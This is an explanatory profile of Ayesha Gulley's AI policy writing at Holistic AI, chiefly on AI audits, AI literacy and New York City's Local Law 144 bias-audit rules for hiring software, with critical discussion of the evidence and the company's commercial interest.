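# Ayesha Gulley's AI policy work at Holistic AI

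## Education, earlier work and roles at Holistic AI

Ayesha Gulley is an AI policy researcher at Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems and sells software for governing them. She works mainly on how governments regulate AI and whether automated systems treat people fairly. Her published writing includes articles for businesses and policymakers on subjects such as risk management and AI literacy, and a peer-reviewed 2024 paper on laws that require employers to test hiring software for bias. She has written nearly all of it with colleagues at the company.

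Gulley came to AI from law and public policy. Her contributor profile on Holistic AI's tracker site lists a "Bachelor's in Law" from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a Master's of Public Administration in Technology Policy from University College London (UCL), without years for either. Holistic AI also began at UCL, but it is not clear whether that connection brought her to the company. She did other work before joining.

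### Encryption policy at the Internet Society

Before Holistic AI, Gulley worked at the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open and secure internet. She advised policymakers on why they should protect and promote strong encryption.

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Training slides from USTTI (2023), a telecommunications training institute in the United States, give a simple example in which every letter moves three places along the alphabet, so that "Hello" becomes "Khoor". The readable original is called the plain text and the scrambled version the cipher text. The key is the number three, which tells the recipient how far to shift the letters back, but someone without it could try all 25 possible shifts in a few minutes. Strong encryption uses far more complicated scrambling, and keys so long that nobody can try them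 all. Encryption is also used to protect stored data and verify the identity of the people communicating, according to Digital Watch's *Exceptional access and the future of internet security* (2019), a report on a session of that year's Internet Governance Forum.

The political argument is mostly about back doors, which are deliberate ways into an encrypted system for the police or intelligence services. Governments that want them argue that criminals use encryption to hide evidence, including evidence of child abuse. The Internet Society replies in its *Encryption Resources* that a flaw introduced into an encryption system makes it less safe for everyone. The Society also counts encryption as a protection against terrorists and hostile governments, so both sides appeal to security. They disagree about whether engineers can build an entrance that only authorised people will ever use. If engineers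 can't, thieves and foreign spies could also use a back door built for the police.

Encryption was one of the Society's flagship projects by 2019, according to Digital Watch, so Gulley worked on a subject close to the organisation's core work, though no public source dates her time there. *Encryption, Bad Bills, and Ripple Effects* (Cross, 2023), an interview with Riana Pfefferkorn, gives some idea of what policy work in this area involves. Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and research scholar at Stanford University, says she studies bills that might reduce the availability of strong encryption, "either overtly or covertly". Specialists are most useful with the covert kind, since a bill can weaken encryption without mentioning it.

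No publication under Gulley's name has surfaced from her time at the Society, so this account of her part in the work relies on one line of biography, which doesn't specify the policymakers she advised or the bills involved. Policy advisers often work through briefings and meetings, so the lack of a byline doesn't mean much by itself.

### Holistic AI and what it sells

Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim founded Holistic AI in 2020 and are now its co-chief executives. Kazim studied chemistry, then took a doctorate in philosophy, and was working on AI ethics in UCL's computer science department when he met Koshiyama, according to Holistic AI's biography of him. The company has offices in London and San Francisco, and its clients include Unilever, Michelin and the insurer Mapfre.

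In its account of its origins, Holistic AI describes the founders' aim in business terms, saying that firms wanted to use AI but had no system of governance that could keep up with it. In an interview with Leavy in *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing*, Kazim instead described the purpose of auditing algorithms as creating "a public standard that could facilitate trust". He also said that he and his colleagues favoured regulating AI, and that the debate over whether to do so was basically settled.

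Holistic AI's main product is a governance platform for listing the AI systems a firm uses, including those it buys from other vendors, and checking them for risks and against the relevant laws. The company also sells Safeguard, which limits what generative AI systems can do, and runs the Tracker, a database of AI laws and incidents. Its two audit services matter most for Gulley's writing.

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system for risks such as bias, poor robustness or loss of privacy. In a September 2023 case study on the UK government's website, Holistic AI divides its own audits into four steps. Suppose that a bank wants an audit of the software it uses to approve loans. The auditors first document the system with the bank and rate its risk from low to high, based on things like where the bank uses it and what data go in and come out. They then assess it against one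 or more of these questions:

- Does it treat individuals or groups unfairly? (bias)
- Could it leak personal or critical data? (privacy)
- Does it do its job badly? (efficacy)
- Does it fail when the data change or when someone attacks it? (robustness)
- Is it hard for users and developers to understand? (explainability)

In the third step, the auditors recommend fixes, which may include changes to the software or only better documentation and clearer responsibilities. Finally, the company declares that the system conforms to a particular standard or law. It can do this conditionally if the client still has repairs to make.

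The client chooses which of the five risks the audit covers, so a system can pass an audit for privacy without anyone checking it for bias. Outsiders learn little from hearing that a system was audited unless they also know the scope. The depth of the audit can also depend on how much access the client gives. Holistic AI both recommends the fixes and certifies the result, which seems like a reason for some caution about how independent the final declaration is.

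A bias audit is a narrower, independent test of whether a tool's results differ between groups such as sexes or ethnicities. Holistic AI sells these audits to employers in New York City because Local Law 144 requires one every year for any automated employment decision tool (AEDT) that an employer uses. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. An AEDT is software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates or employees to help an employer decide whom to hire or promote. A program that ranks applicants by their CVs could be one.

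In a second case study, Holistic AI explains what the New York product does. For a tool that sorts people into "yes" and "no", the platform compares the share of each group that gets a "yes". If the tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6, which is their rate divided by the men's. If a tool gives scores instead, the platform first counts how many people in each group score above the median. It does this for sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. The employer then gets an internal report and a summary of results. The law requires the employer to publish the summary on its website.

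The public therefore sees a summary, and the company's clients can "shape how it is presented", though Holistic AI says this is meant to keep product descriptions accurate. According to the case study, concerns also remained about exactly which employers and tools the law covered, even after enforcement had begun.

Holistic AI sells help with the EU AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the New York law, and its staff write articles explaining the same laws. "NYC Bias Audit" is both a service and a category on its blog. When a government requires independent audits, the company gains potential customers, so it has a financial interest in some of its researchers' conclusions. This doesn't show that the conclusions are wrong, and people who carry out audits learn things about these laws that others would miss. But it is a reason to examine the company's arguments for more auditing more carefully,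 including any in Gulley's work.

### Job titles and dates

OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, lists Gulley as a contributor and gives her title at Holistic AI as Senior Policy Associate. Holistic AI's own tracker site lists her as Policy Product Manager. Neither site gives a date for the title.

The evidence doesn't settle whether Gulley was Senior Policy Associate or Policy Product Manager first, though the natural guess is that she was an associate first. The first of the 25 articles on her tracker profile introduces the Atlas, an interactive world map of AI laws and incidents, and Holistic AI (2024) reported its launch in the company's news for November of that year. The company was therefore still showing the title Policy Product Manager at about that time or later. Her OECD.AI biography appears beside an article from November 2025,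 which would make Senior Policy Associate the more recent title. But contributors often don't update their biographies, and hers could date from her first article for the site in 2023.

Holistic AI doesn't explain what a Policy Product Manager does. The title would fit work on the Tracker, a product based on policy research. The company describes the Tracker as a central store of AI legislation, legal actions, penalties and incidents, with almost 3,000 entries. It includes the Atlas and a Feed, the latter introduced in June 2024. Gulley's name on an article about the Atlas is consistent with work on the Tracker, but the profile of Hilliard, a researcher, lists the same article.

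Her starting date is also uncertain. The earliest dated article with her name on it appeared on OECD.AI on 16 May 2023, but she may have joined earlier, and there is one piece of weak evidence for this. *Lost in Transl(A)t(I)on* (Gulley and Hilliard, 2024), a post comparing legal definitions of AI, is dated 1 February 2024. An updated version on the company's main blog sits among posts from December 2022, which suggests that the first version came out then. However, the blog's index has no bylines, and Gulley could have become an author only when the piece was revised.

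Gulley's most recent dated work is *A Socio-technical approach to AI literacy*, which she wrote with Hilliard and which OECD.AI published on 20 November 2025. Based on that article's date, her last known role is Senior Policy Associate at Holistic AI, though that job title may predate the article. No later employer has been found.

### Co-authors

Gulley's most frequent co-author is Airlie Hilliard, a Senior Researcher at Holistic AI and a doctoral researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London. Hilliard studies bias and fairness in recruitment algorithms, the subject of the 2024 paper. Hilliard's Holistic AI profile, *Airlie Hilliard*, lists 110 articles, more than four times as many as Gulley's, and the two lists overlap.

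In December 2023, Gulley, Hilliard and Siddhant Chatterjee published an article in favour of comprehensive AI audits. Chatterjee is a Public Policy and Governance Strategist at the company and, like Gulley, has a master's degree from UCL, in digital technologies and policy, according to the OECD.AI profile *Siddhant Chatterjee*. Gulley and Hilliard wrote the May 2023 article on risk management with Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra and Imani Wilson. Kachra, a Public Policy Associate at the company, has a master's degree in social and public policy from the London School of Economics. Wilson is a researcher there and has studied law at Brunel University. The company's founders, Koshiyama and Kazim, are co-authors of the 2024 paper.

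The arguments in Gulley and Hilliard's joint work belong to everyone who signed it. Gulley trained in law and policy and Hilliard researches algorithmic bias, but one could only guess from that who wrote which parts.

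## Articles on risk management, audits and AI literacy, 2023 to 2025

Gulley's earliest dated article is *Lawsuits in the United States point to a need for AI risk management systems*, from May 2023. She and her co-authors argue that every business using AI should adopt a framework for AI risk management, the continuing work of identifying, measuring and reducing the harms its AI systems may cause. They expect this to protect the public and help the business avoid lawsuits.

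### Lawsuits and risk management

Most of the examples come from hiring and insurance. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination laws, had sued iTutorGroup, which provides English lessons to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and it sought back pay and damages for more than 200 applicants.

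In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Since 2018, he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs at companies thought to use Workday, and all had rejected him. He claims that the software disadvantages Black, disabled and older applicants, while Workday says the case has no merit. Jacqueline Huskey sued the insurer State Farm in late 2022, claiming that its software discriminated against Black policyholders. Her lawsuit cites a survey of about 800 homeowners, in which Black customers had more delays with their claims than white customers.

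No court had decided the Workday or State Farm case when the article came out. Gulley and her co-authors acknowledge this but still write that the cases "present evidence of disparate impact", meaning that a practice harms one group more than another. That is too strong a claim to base on allegations. The survey is better evidence, but it compares how State Farm treated its customers, so it can't show whether the software or the company's agents caused the difference.

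They advise firms to ask about bias before buying AI and to keep checking the results afterwards, because many firms buy AI from other companies without knowing how well it works for different groups. They also advise firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems, document them, monitor them centrally and have a process for passing problems to someone who can act. They point to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency, NIST, released in January 2023.

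One reason they give for checking vendors is that whoever uses an algorithm is liable for the harm it does. But Mobley sued Workday, which supplies the software, rather than the employers who turned him down. If his approach succeeds, vendors will have as much reason to worry about liability as their customers.

A bigger problem is that this kind of risk management is best at finding harms that a company doesn't know about. If the EEOC was right about iTutorGroup, the software applied a simple age limit that excluded women over 55, and the company didn't need a monitoring programme to discover that. The authors also discuss Clearview AI, which took 3 billion photos from websites without people's consent and sold a facial recognition database to more than 600 agencies and companies. They suggest anonymising personal data, among other protections. But Clearview's product was meant to identify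 people, so the company needed to stop doing what it had set out to do, as did iTutorGroup.

Workday said it already had a risk-based review process. A company can have such a process, good or bad, and still end up in court. The article doesn't compare firms that use a risk framework with firms that don't, so it doesn't show how much harm a framework prevents.

Their most encouraging example is the Apple Card. Customers accused its issuer, Goldman Sachs, of discrimination against women, but New York's financial regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found none. Goldman Sachs also explained which factors it used. They credit explainability with clearing the bank, though the regulator's statistics seem to have been the main reason.

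Governments have since endorsed much the same general advice. In February 2026 the OECD issued guidance on how businesses should find and respond to AI risks, with the support of all its member countries, 17 other governments and the EU.

### The argument for holistic audits

In *The argument for holistic AI audits*, which OECD.AI published on 19 December 2023, Gulley, Chatterjee and Hilliard argue that the best audits examine both the results a system produces and how an organisation builds and runs it. They call such audits "holistic", a word that is also part of their employer's name. Before New York's bias audit law took effect, Holistic AI had promoted an article that proposed auditing transparency, robustness and privacy as well as bias.

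An auditor can examine the system's data, including its training examples and its current inputs and outputs. The auditor can also study the model, including its objectives and settings, or the development process, including design decisions and documentation. Auditors can do this work before the system is finished and recommend changes while developers are still designing it.

The audit goes through the same four stages as the ones Holistic AI sells. Suppose that an auditor is checking a tool that ranks job applicants:

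1. **Triage:** She finds out how the employer uses the tool and how good the documentation is.
2. **Assessment:** She compares the results for different groups and checks whether the training data represent them all. She also looks for information that could stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity, and asks how the developers chose it.
3. **Mitigation:** If the postcode is causing unequal results, the developers can remove it or give it less weight. They can also retrain the model on a more balanced sample.
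4. **Assurance:** Besides making the final declaration, she sets expectations for monitoring the tool and for who is responsible if it fails.

The authors say this works best when auditors can see inside the model and read the records of how developers selected and tested it. An auditor who sees only the results could discover that women get lower scores but not why.

Two laws already required independent audits, but the authors think each kind of audit is incomplete. New York's Local Law 144 requires an outcome audit, which can miss an unlawful method of producing equal results. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly governance audit of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its auditors examine things like risk assessments, transparency and crisis plans. The authors worry that an auditor who never measured the results might not notice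 that a platform's sensible procedures don't work.

According to the OECD site's summary of the article, comprehensive audits "could be essential for compliance with some regulations". Yet neither of these two laws requires the combined audit that the authors want. They name the EU's AI Liability Directive as the law that makes it essential. The directive was meant to make it easier to claim damages for harm from AI, but it was only a proposal, and the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The case for combined audits therefore depends on whether they find more problems than narrower ones.

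The claim is plausible, but the paper supports it with the example of a hypothetical employer rather than actual audits, and doesn't discuss the cost. Specialists at a conference on algorithmic auditing also wanted audits to cover the social and technical sides of a system from start to finish, according to Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits*. But they said that poor understanding of how to do such audits was holding back progress.

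Gulley and her co-authors describe auditors as free from conflicts of interest, but they don't explain who should choose or pay them. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that external audits need credible standards, and that industry-led audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. This objection is awkward for Holistic AI, which earns more from wider audits.

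### Articles for the Holistic AI Tracker

Gulley's contributor page on the Tracker shows summaries of five of her 25 articles. One is the lawsuits article, which the company posted there on 11 July 2023 as *AI and Lawsuits*, so the 25 overlap with her work for OECD.AI. Three others, on standards, small firms and definitions of AI, are free to read on the company's main site. The articles on standards and small firms have no byline or date there, but their openings match the summaries on Gulley's page.

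Holistic AI's *The Intersection of AI Standards with Governance, Risk, and Compliance* is a guide to technical standards, which set out agreed terms, methods or requirements. It argues that companies need a common set of rules because regulators in different countries use different language for AI. Some standards only define terms, such as ISO/IEC 22989, which covers more than 110 concepts. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and independent assessors can certify organisations that do this. Others give ways to measure things such as bias, or set levels of performance. As the guide describes them, none of the listed standards specifies how much bias is too much, which is often what people disagree about.

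The guide describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a draft. AI Standards Hub cites the finished version as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, so the guide must date from 2023 or earlier. The EU's own standards have taken longer. Some European organisations say they can't comply with the EU AI Act without the standards they were promised, according to IAPP's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*.

Holistic AI's *What Considerations Have Been Made for SMEs Under the EU AI Act?* dates from the final stages before the Act's adoption in 2024. The Act applies to small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees and fall under a financial limit, but gives them some help. They get free priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision before selling it. They can also submit simpler documentation and pay lower fees for the assessment that a high-risk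 system must pass.

Judging by the company's figures, lower assessment fees won't help very much. The company estimates that compliance costs €9,500 to €14,500 for each high-risk system, including €3,500 to €7,500 for the assessment. A quality management system could cost up to another €400,000, which a discount on the assessment wouldn't reduce. The company accepts that small firms will still have to spend a lot, and ends by offering its services.

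The help for small firms was in Article 55 of the draft EU AI Act. In the final Act, *Article 62* gives small firms with a registered office or branch in the EU priority access to regulatory sandboxes. Member states had until 2 August 2026 to get at least one sandbox running, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's April 2026 briefing, *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Small firms also had to wait for the standards. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, wrote in an opinion piece that the European standards bodies had published only 15 of the 45 standards the Act needed. The Alliance was arguing for a delay in enforcement, so it had a reason to stress the gaps.

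The article on definitions of AI is the most substantial of the three. Gulley and Hilliard published the open version on 19 February 2024 and updated it that August. They compare 18 definitions, counting successive drafts of the same text separately. Their criteria are what an AI system produces, what humans do, how autonomous the system is and what technology it uses. These details can determine whether a law covers a company's software. One California draft circularly defined AI as a machine learning system and machine learning as an application of AI. A later draft fixed this but still left out any AI that doesn't use machine learning.

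They find that most definitions agree on the outputs, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, and differ most on the technology. Some of their other conclusions are weaker. They write that every definition except the UK data protection regulator's gives humans a role, but their table leaves that column blank for six of the 18, including the newest OECD and EU versions. They also suggest that the EU's reference to "adaptiveness" could exclude software that doesn't keep learning after release, but the EU wording, that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness", seems to make it optional.

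The final EU Act kept that wording. Of the other texts, Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same month.

Gulley and Hilliard saw signs that lawmakers were converging on the OECD's definition of AI. They were partly right, since Aspen Digital now sorts nearly all legal definitions into four families, including the OECD's. But agreement wouldn't guarantee a good definition. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) studied 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would count a sundial as AI and another third had no definition.

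### AI literacy

Gulley and Hilliard's most recent article, *A Socio-technical approach to AI literacy*, is about teaching people the knowledge and skills they need to use AI tools competently and judge their output. They argue that most training is either technical, with lessons in programming and machine learning, or about ethics and AI's effects on society. They want organisations to teach both together, because the harm or benefit from a tool depends on its design and on who uses it and where. The same software can help workers in one company and replace them in another, depending on what managers decide.

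Their framework has four dimensions:

- **Understanding AI:** knowing how AI works, being able to use common tools and keeping up as they change.
- **Critical thinking and evaluation:** checking what AI produces for bias and bad reasoning.
- **Responsible use:** knowing the ethical risks and benefits, and the principles and rules on matters such as privacy and fairness.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** understanding how AI affects people's behaviour, and keeping human judgment and accountability in decisions.

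Chatbots are an example of how these fit together. A chatbot learns from text that mostly reflects dominant points of view, so employees who know this have a reason to check its answers for omissions. Chatbots are also less useful for specialised or original work, according to the article. That claim became outdated within a year, which is a good reason to follow the article's advice to keep training up to date.

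The EU AI Act has its own literacy duty, which Gulley and Hilliard don't mention. It took effect on 2 February 2025, as Holistic AI notes elsewhere. In its original form, it requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. On 19 November 2025, the day before the article came out, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy, so the original wording may no longer apply.

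Gulley and Hilliard present survey figures but don't test their framework. In one survey, 81% of 1,000 hiring managers called AI skills a hiring priority. In another, 40% of employers expected to cut staff by 2030 as AI automates tasks. These figures are a reason to want training, but they don't show that combined training works better than either kind alone. A company could test this by giving some employees technical lessons and others the combined course, then comparing how many mistakes each group catches in a chatbot's work.

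The article also seems inconsistent about how much training can do. It says that individual choices about using AI determine whether it is beneficial or detrimental, but in its own example of the same software in two companies, the outcome depends on management. Even an excellent course in AI doesn't guarantee that an employee won't lose their job to it.

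## The 2024 paper on bias audit laws and the evidence since

Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues published *Bias audit laws*, Gulley's only known peer-reviewed paper, in the *International Review of Law, Computers & Technology* in September 2024. They review laws, lawsuits and other people's research, without presenting new data, to assess how well bias audit laws prevent bias in hiring software. They conclude that New York's Local Law 144, which Gulley and two colleagues had called incomplete in their 2023 article on holistic audits, is a good start but can't prevent bias by itself.

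### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The bias audit has no pass mark. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the detailed rules and enforces them, says in its guidance that employers don't have to act on a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a bad result could count against an employer in court.

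In one of the DCWP's examples, a tool selects 52% of white applicants, the highest rate of any group, and 44% of Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Employers often judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines that a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The New York rules don't mention this threshold.

Hilliard and colleagues point out that the four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups. In the same DCWP example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The auditor could also leave out this ratio, because the group makes up less than 2% of the applicants. The rule can also give a different result from another common test, which checks whether a gap is more than two standard deviations from what chance would produce. US courts sometimes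 prefer that test.

### The problem with the median

For tools that give scores, the audit counts everyone above the median score of the whole sample as having passed, but employers can set the real cutoff at any score.

In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 men and 4 women. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, because 16% of the men and 4% of the women were selected, but the published audit would still show 1.0.

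The DCWP first proposed comparing average scores, then switched to the median in December 2022. The next month, in the public comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), Holistic AI objected that the median could be misleading when scores have two peaks. The DCWP kept the median in its final rules in April 2023.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, looked for the problem in real recruitment data. All four authors worked at Holistic AI, and two of them, Hilliard and Koshiyama, also wrote the 2024 paper. A recruitment company gave them scores for 77,460 candidates from ten models. Each model scored people from 0 to 100, and the company used 50 as its cutoff. The researchers calculated impact ratios at that cutoff and at the median, for sex and for ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the two methods agreed about which groups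 fell below 0.8. The other four all concerned ethnicity:

| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Predictor 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Predictor 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Predictor 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The median test gave a false alarm for predictor 2 and missed a low ratio for the other three. The miss for predictor 1 hardly counts, since its two ratios are almost the same. That leaves two clear misses in 20 comparisons, so the flaw was uncommon at this company. It could be worse at a company that takes only its top few candidates, because the cutoff would be much further from the median. The 2024 paper describes only the results for predictor 3 and doesn't mention the other nine models.

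Filippi and colleagues suggest two other measures, both with a threshold of 0.8: the average impact ratio over every possible cutoff, and the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. In the two clear misses, the average is 0.83 and 0.84, so it would have missed them too. The share is 0.65 and 0.66, so it catches both.

They accept that testing at the employer's actual cutoff is better when the auditor knows it. This seems like the simplest fix, but the DCWP allows audits that pool data from several employers, and those auditors might have to test several cutoffs.

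### What else the audits miss

A better ratio would still measure only a tool's results. Hilliard and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from past decisions in which managers recommended more men than women for interviews. A developer can relabel some of the men as rejected and some of the women as recommended, so that the model learns to treat the groups more equally. US law bans changing people's scores according to their group. Hilliard and colleagues think changing the training data this way might also be open to challenge, but an auditor who saw only the results would find nothing wrong.

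The required audits also leave out age and disability. Older people tend to be less confident with technology and to behave more formally in video interviews, and some tools are hard for disabled people to use. iTutorGroup, the tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants, paid $365,000 to settle with the EEOC. An auditor following the New York rules wouldn't have had to check that software for age discrimination.

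Many employers don't need an audit. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a score and an interview is therefore not covered. The authors think this definition lets many employers argue that the law doesn't apply to them.

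They also consider the fines too small. The law allows up to $500 each for a first violation and any others on the same day, then $500 to $1,500 for each later one. They imagine an employer that assesses graduates for one working week a year without an audit or any notice to candidates, which makes two violations a day for five days. The maximum fines would be $1,000 for the first day and $12,000 for the other four (eight violations at $1,500), or $13,000 in total. They say, without giving a price, that an audit might cost much more, so the employer's lawyers could decide to risk the fine.

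The authors say it is unclear whether the city would count violations by the day or by the candidate. The law partly answers this by making each day of using an unaudited tool a separate violation. But it also penalises failure to notify "a candidate or an employee", which could mean a violation for each person. If the employer in the example assessed 20 people a day, the maximum would then be $136,500 rather than $13,000. The fines also add up for an employer that uses a tool all year.

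The paper compares New York's fines with a maximum of €7 million under the EU AI Act, but that figure is too low, so the gap is wider than the paper suggests. The Act as published in July 2024 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules on high-risk systems, which include hiring software. For banned uses of AI, the limit is €35 million or 7%.

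### The proposed remedies

The authors prefer the approach of S7623, a New York State bill from August 2023. It would have required auditors to examine which attributes a tool uses and whether these are scientifically valid ways to judge someone's ability to do the job. Auditors would also have checked the training data, looked for attributes that stand in for protected characteristics, and considered whether disabled people could use the tool. This is close to the holistic audit Gulley had already argued for.

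But employers that won't publish a table of ratios may be even less willing to hand over their models and training data. The authors recognise this and note that the bill didn't protect trade secrets. They suggest following the EU's Digital Services Act, which binds auditors to professional secrecy. S7623 would have lapsed unless the legislature passed it by the end of its 2023–2024 session, and there is no sign that it did.

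Their other remedy is for lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists to design audits together. Psychologists already study whether a test gives different scores to groups with the same underlying ability, and computer scientists check whether a model makes errors at the same rate for each group. These methods test whether scores are accurate as well as equal. They are harder to use in hiring, though, because an employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The paper doesn't recommend a measure for regulators to adopt, and calls for more research.

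### How many employers publish audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers to find out how they were responding to the law. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023. In the final count, 18 employers had audit reports, 13 had notices to candidates, and only 11 had both.

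Hilliard and colleagues cite this study but report 8 audits instead of 18, probably by dropping a digit. They also place the search in the first week of enforcement, more than three months too early. With the correct number, the share of employers with a published audit rises from 2% to 5%, so their point about low numbers still holds.

It is harder to say how many employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use this kind of software, or might use it in a way the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is complying. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for jobs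 in New York.

The 2024 paper first says that nobody can determine whether employers are breaking the law or fall outside it, but its conclusion calls loopholes the likely explanation. The 23 replies give that explanation some support, though employers that were breaking the law had little reason to admit it.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for a companion study in 2024. Several auditors told them about clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, as Wright and colleagues report. A low ratio could help someone who wanted to sue, so lawyers might see publishing it as a bigger risk than the fine. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Employers publishing good results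 and hiding bad ones could explain the difference, though the auditors were giving impressions rather than data.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. Most of the team came from universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This seems to contradict the earlier study because the two teams counted different things. A full audit contains 23 ratios, and a single low one, even for a small group, puts the whole audit in the 53%.

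Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and also rejects 50 people whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women, the tool selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.6.

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many people had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They admit that this case is unlikely, since it assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. If the people with missing data resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

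The rules allow auditors to use test data when an employer doesn't have enough real hiring records, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Gerchick and colleagues also object to the median for the same reason as the Holistic AI researchers, and recommend measuring differences across the whole range of scores. They also propose a public register of audits, which the 2024 paper does not. Employers would have to file an audit before using a tool, which would deal with audits that employers hide or quietly replace.

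### Enforcement since 2023

The city relies heavily on complaints to enforce the law. But a rejected candidate can complain about an unaudited tool only if she knows the employer used one, and an employer that ignores the law probably won't tell her.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The DCWP had trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The audit described enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

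The DCWP received two complaints in the whole period, according to the vendor article *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. When the auditors made 12 test calls about the law, only three went to the right place. The 2024 paper concentrates on the size of the fines, but an employer that expected no checks would have had little reason to worry about even a much larger fine.

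The DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI is a bias auditor and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025, and no fine has become public since.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Illinois rules that took effect in January 2026 instead require notice when employers use AI in employment decisions and ban discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

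### The authors' commercial interest

The paper's disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest. All four authors list Holistic AI as their employer, but the statement doesn't mention that the company sells the audits under discussion. Holistic AI also has a large share of this small market. It and DCI each produced 20% of the reports collected by Gerchick and colleagues, more than any other auditor. Wright and colleagues report that one Holistic AI audit, for the property company Lendlease, gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity, but they don't explain why.

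The authors should have disclosed this interest, especially since two of them founded the company. In January 2023, a member of the public wrote to the DCWP that AI auditing was becoming an industry with its own economic interests. The final rules bar auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or vendor, but auditors don't need any qualification or official approval.

However, much of the paper goes against the company's interest. Holistic AI warns employers on its sales page, *NYC Local Law 144*, that improper audits leave them vulnerable to penalties, but its researchers wrote that an employer might save money by paying the penalties instead. They also wrote that the required measure can miss bias, which doesn't help sell audits that use it. Researchers who don't sell audits have since found many of the same weaknesses.

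The proposal for wider audits needs more caution because it would create more work for auditors such as Holistic AI. Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to have more access and to test for more kinds of discrimination, so support for the idea doesn't come only from Holistic AI. But none of these studies measured whether either kind of audit made hiring fairer.
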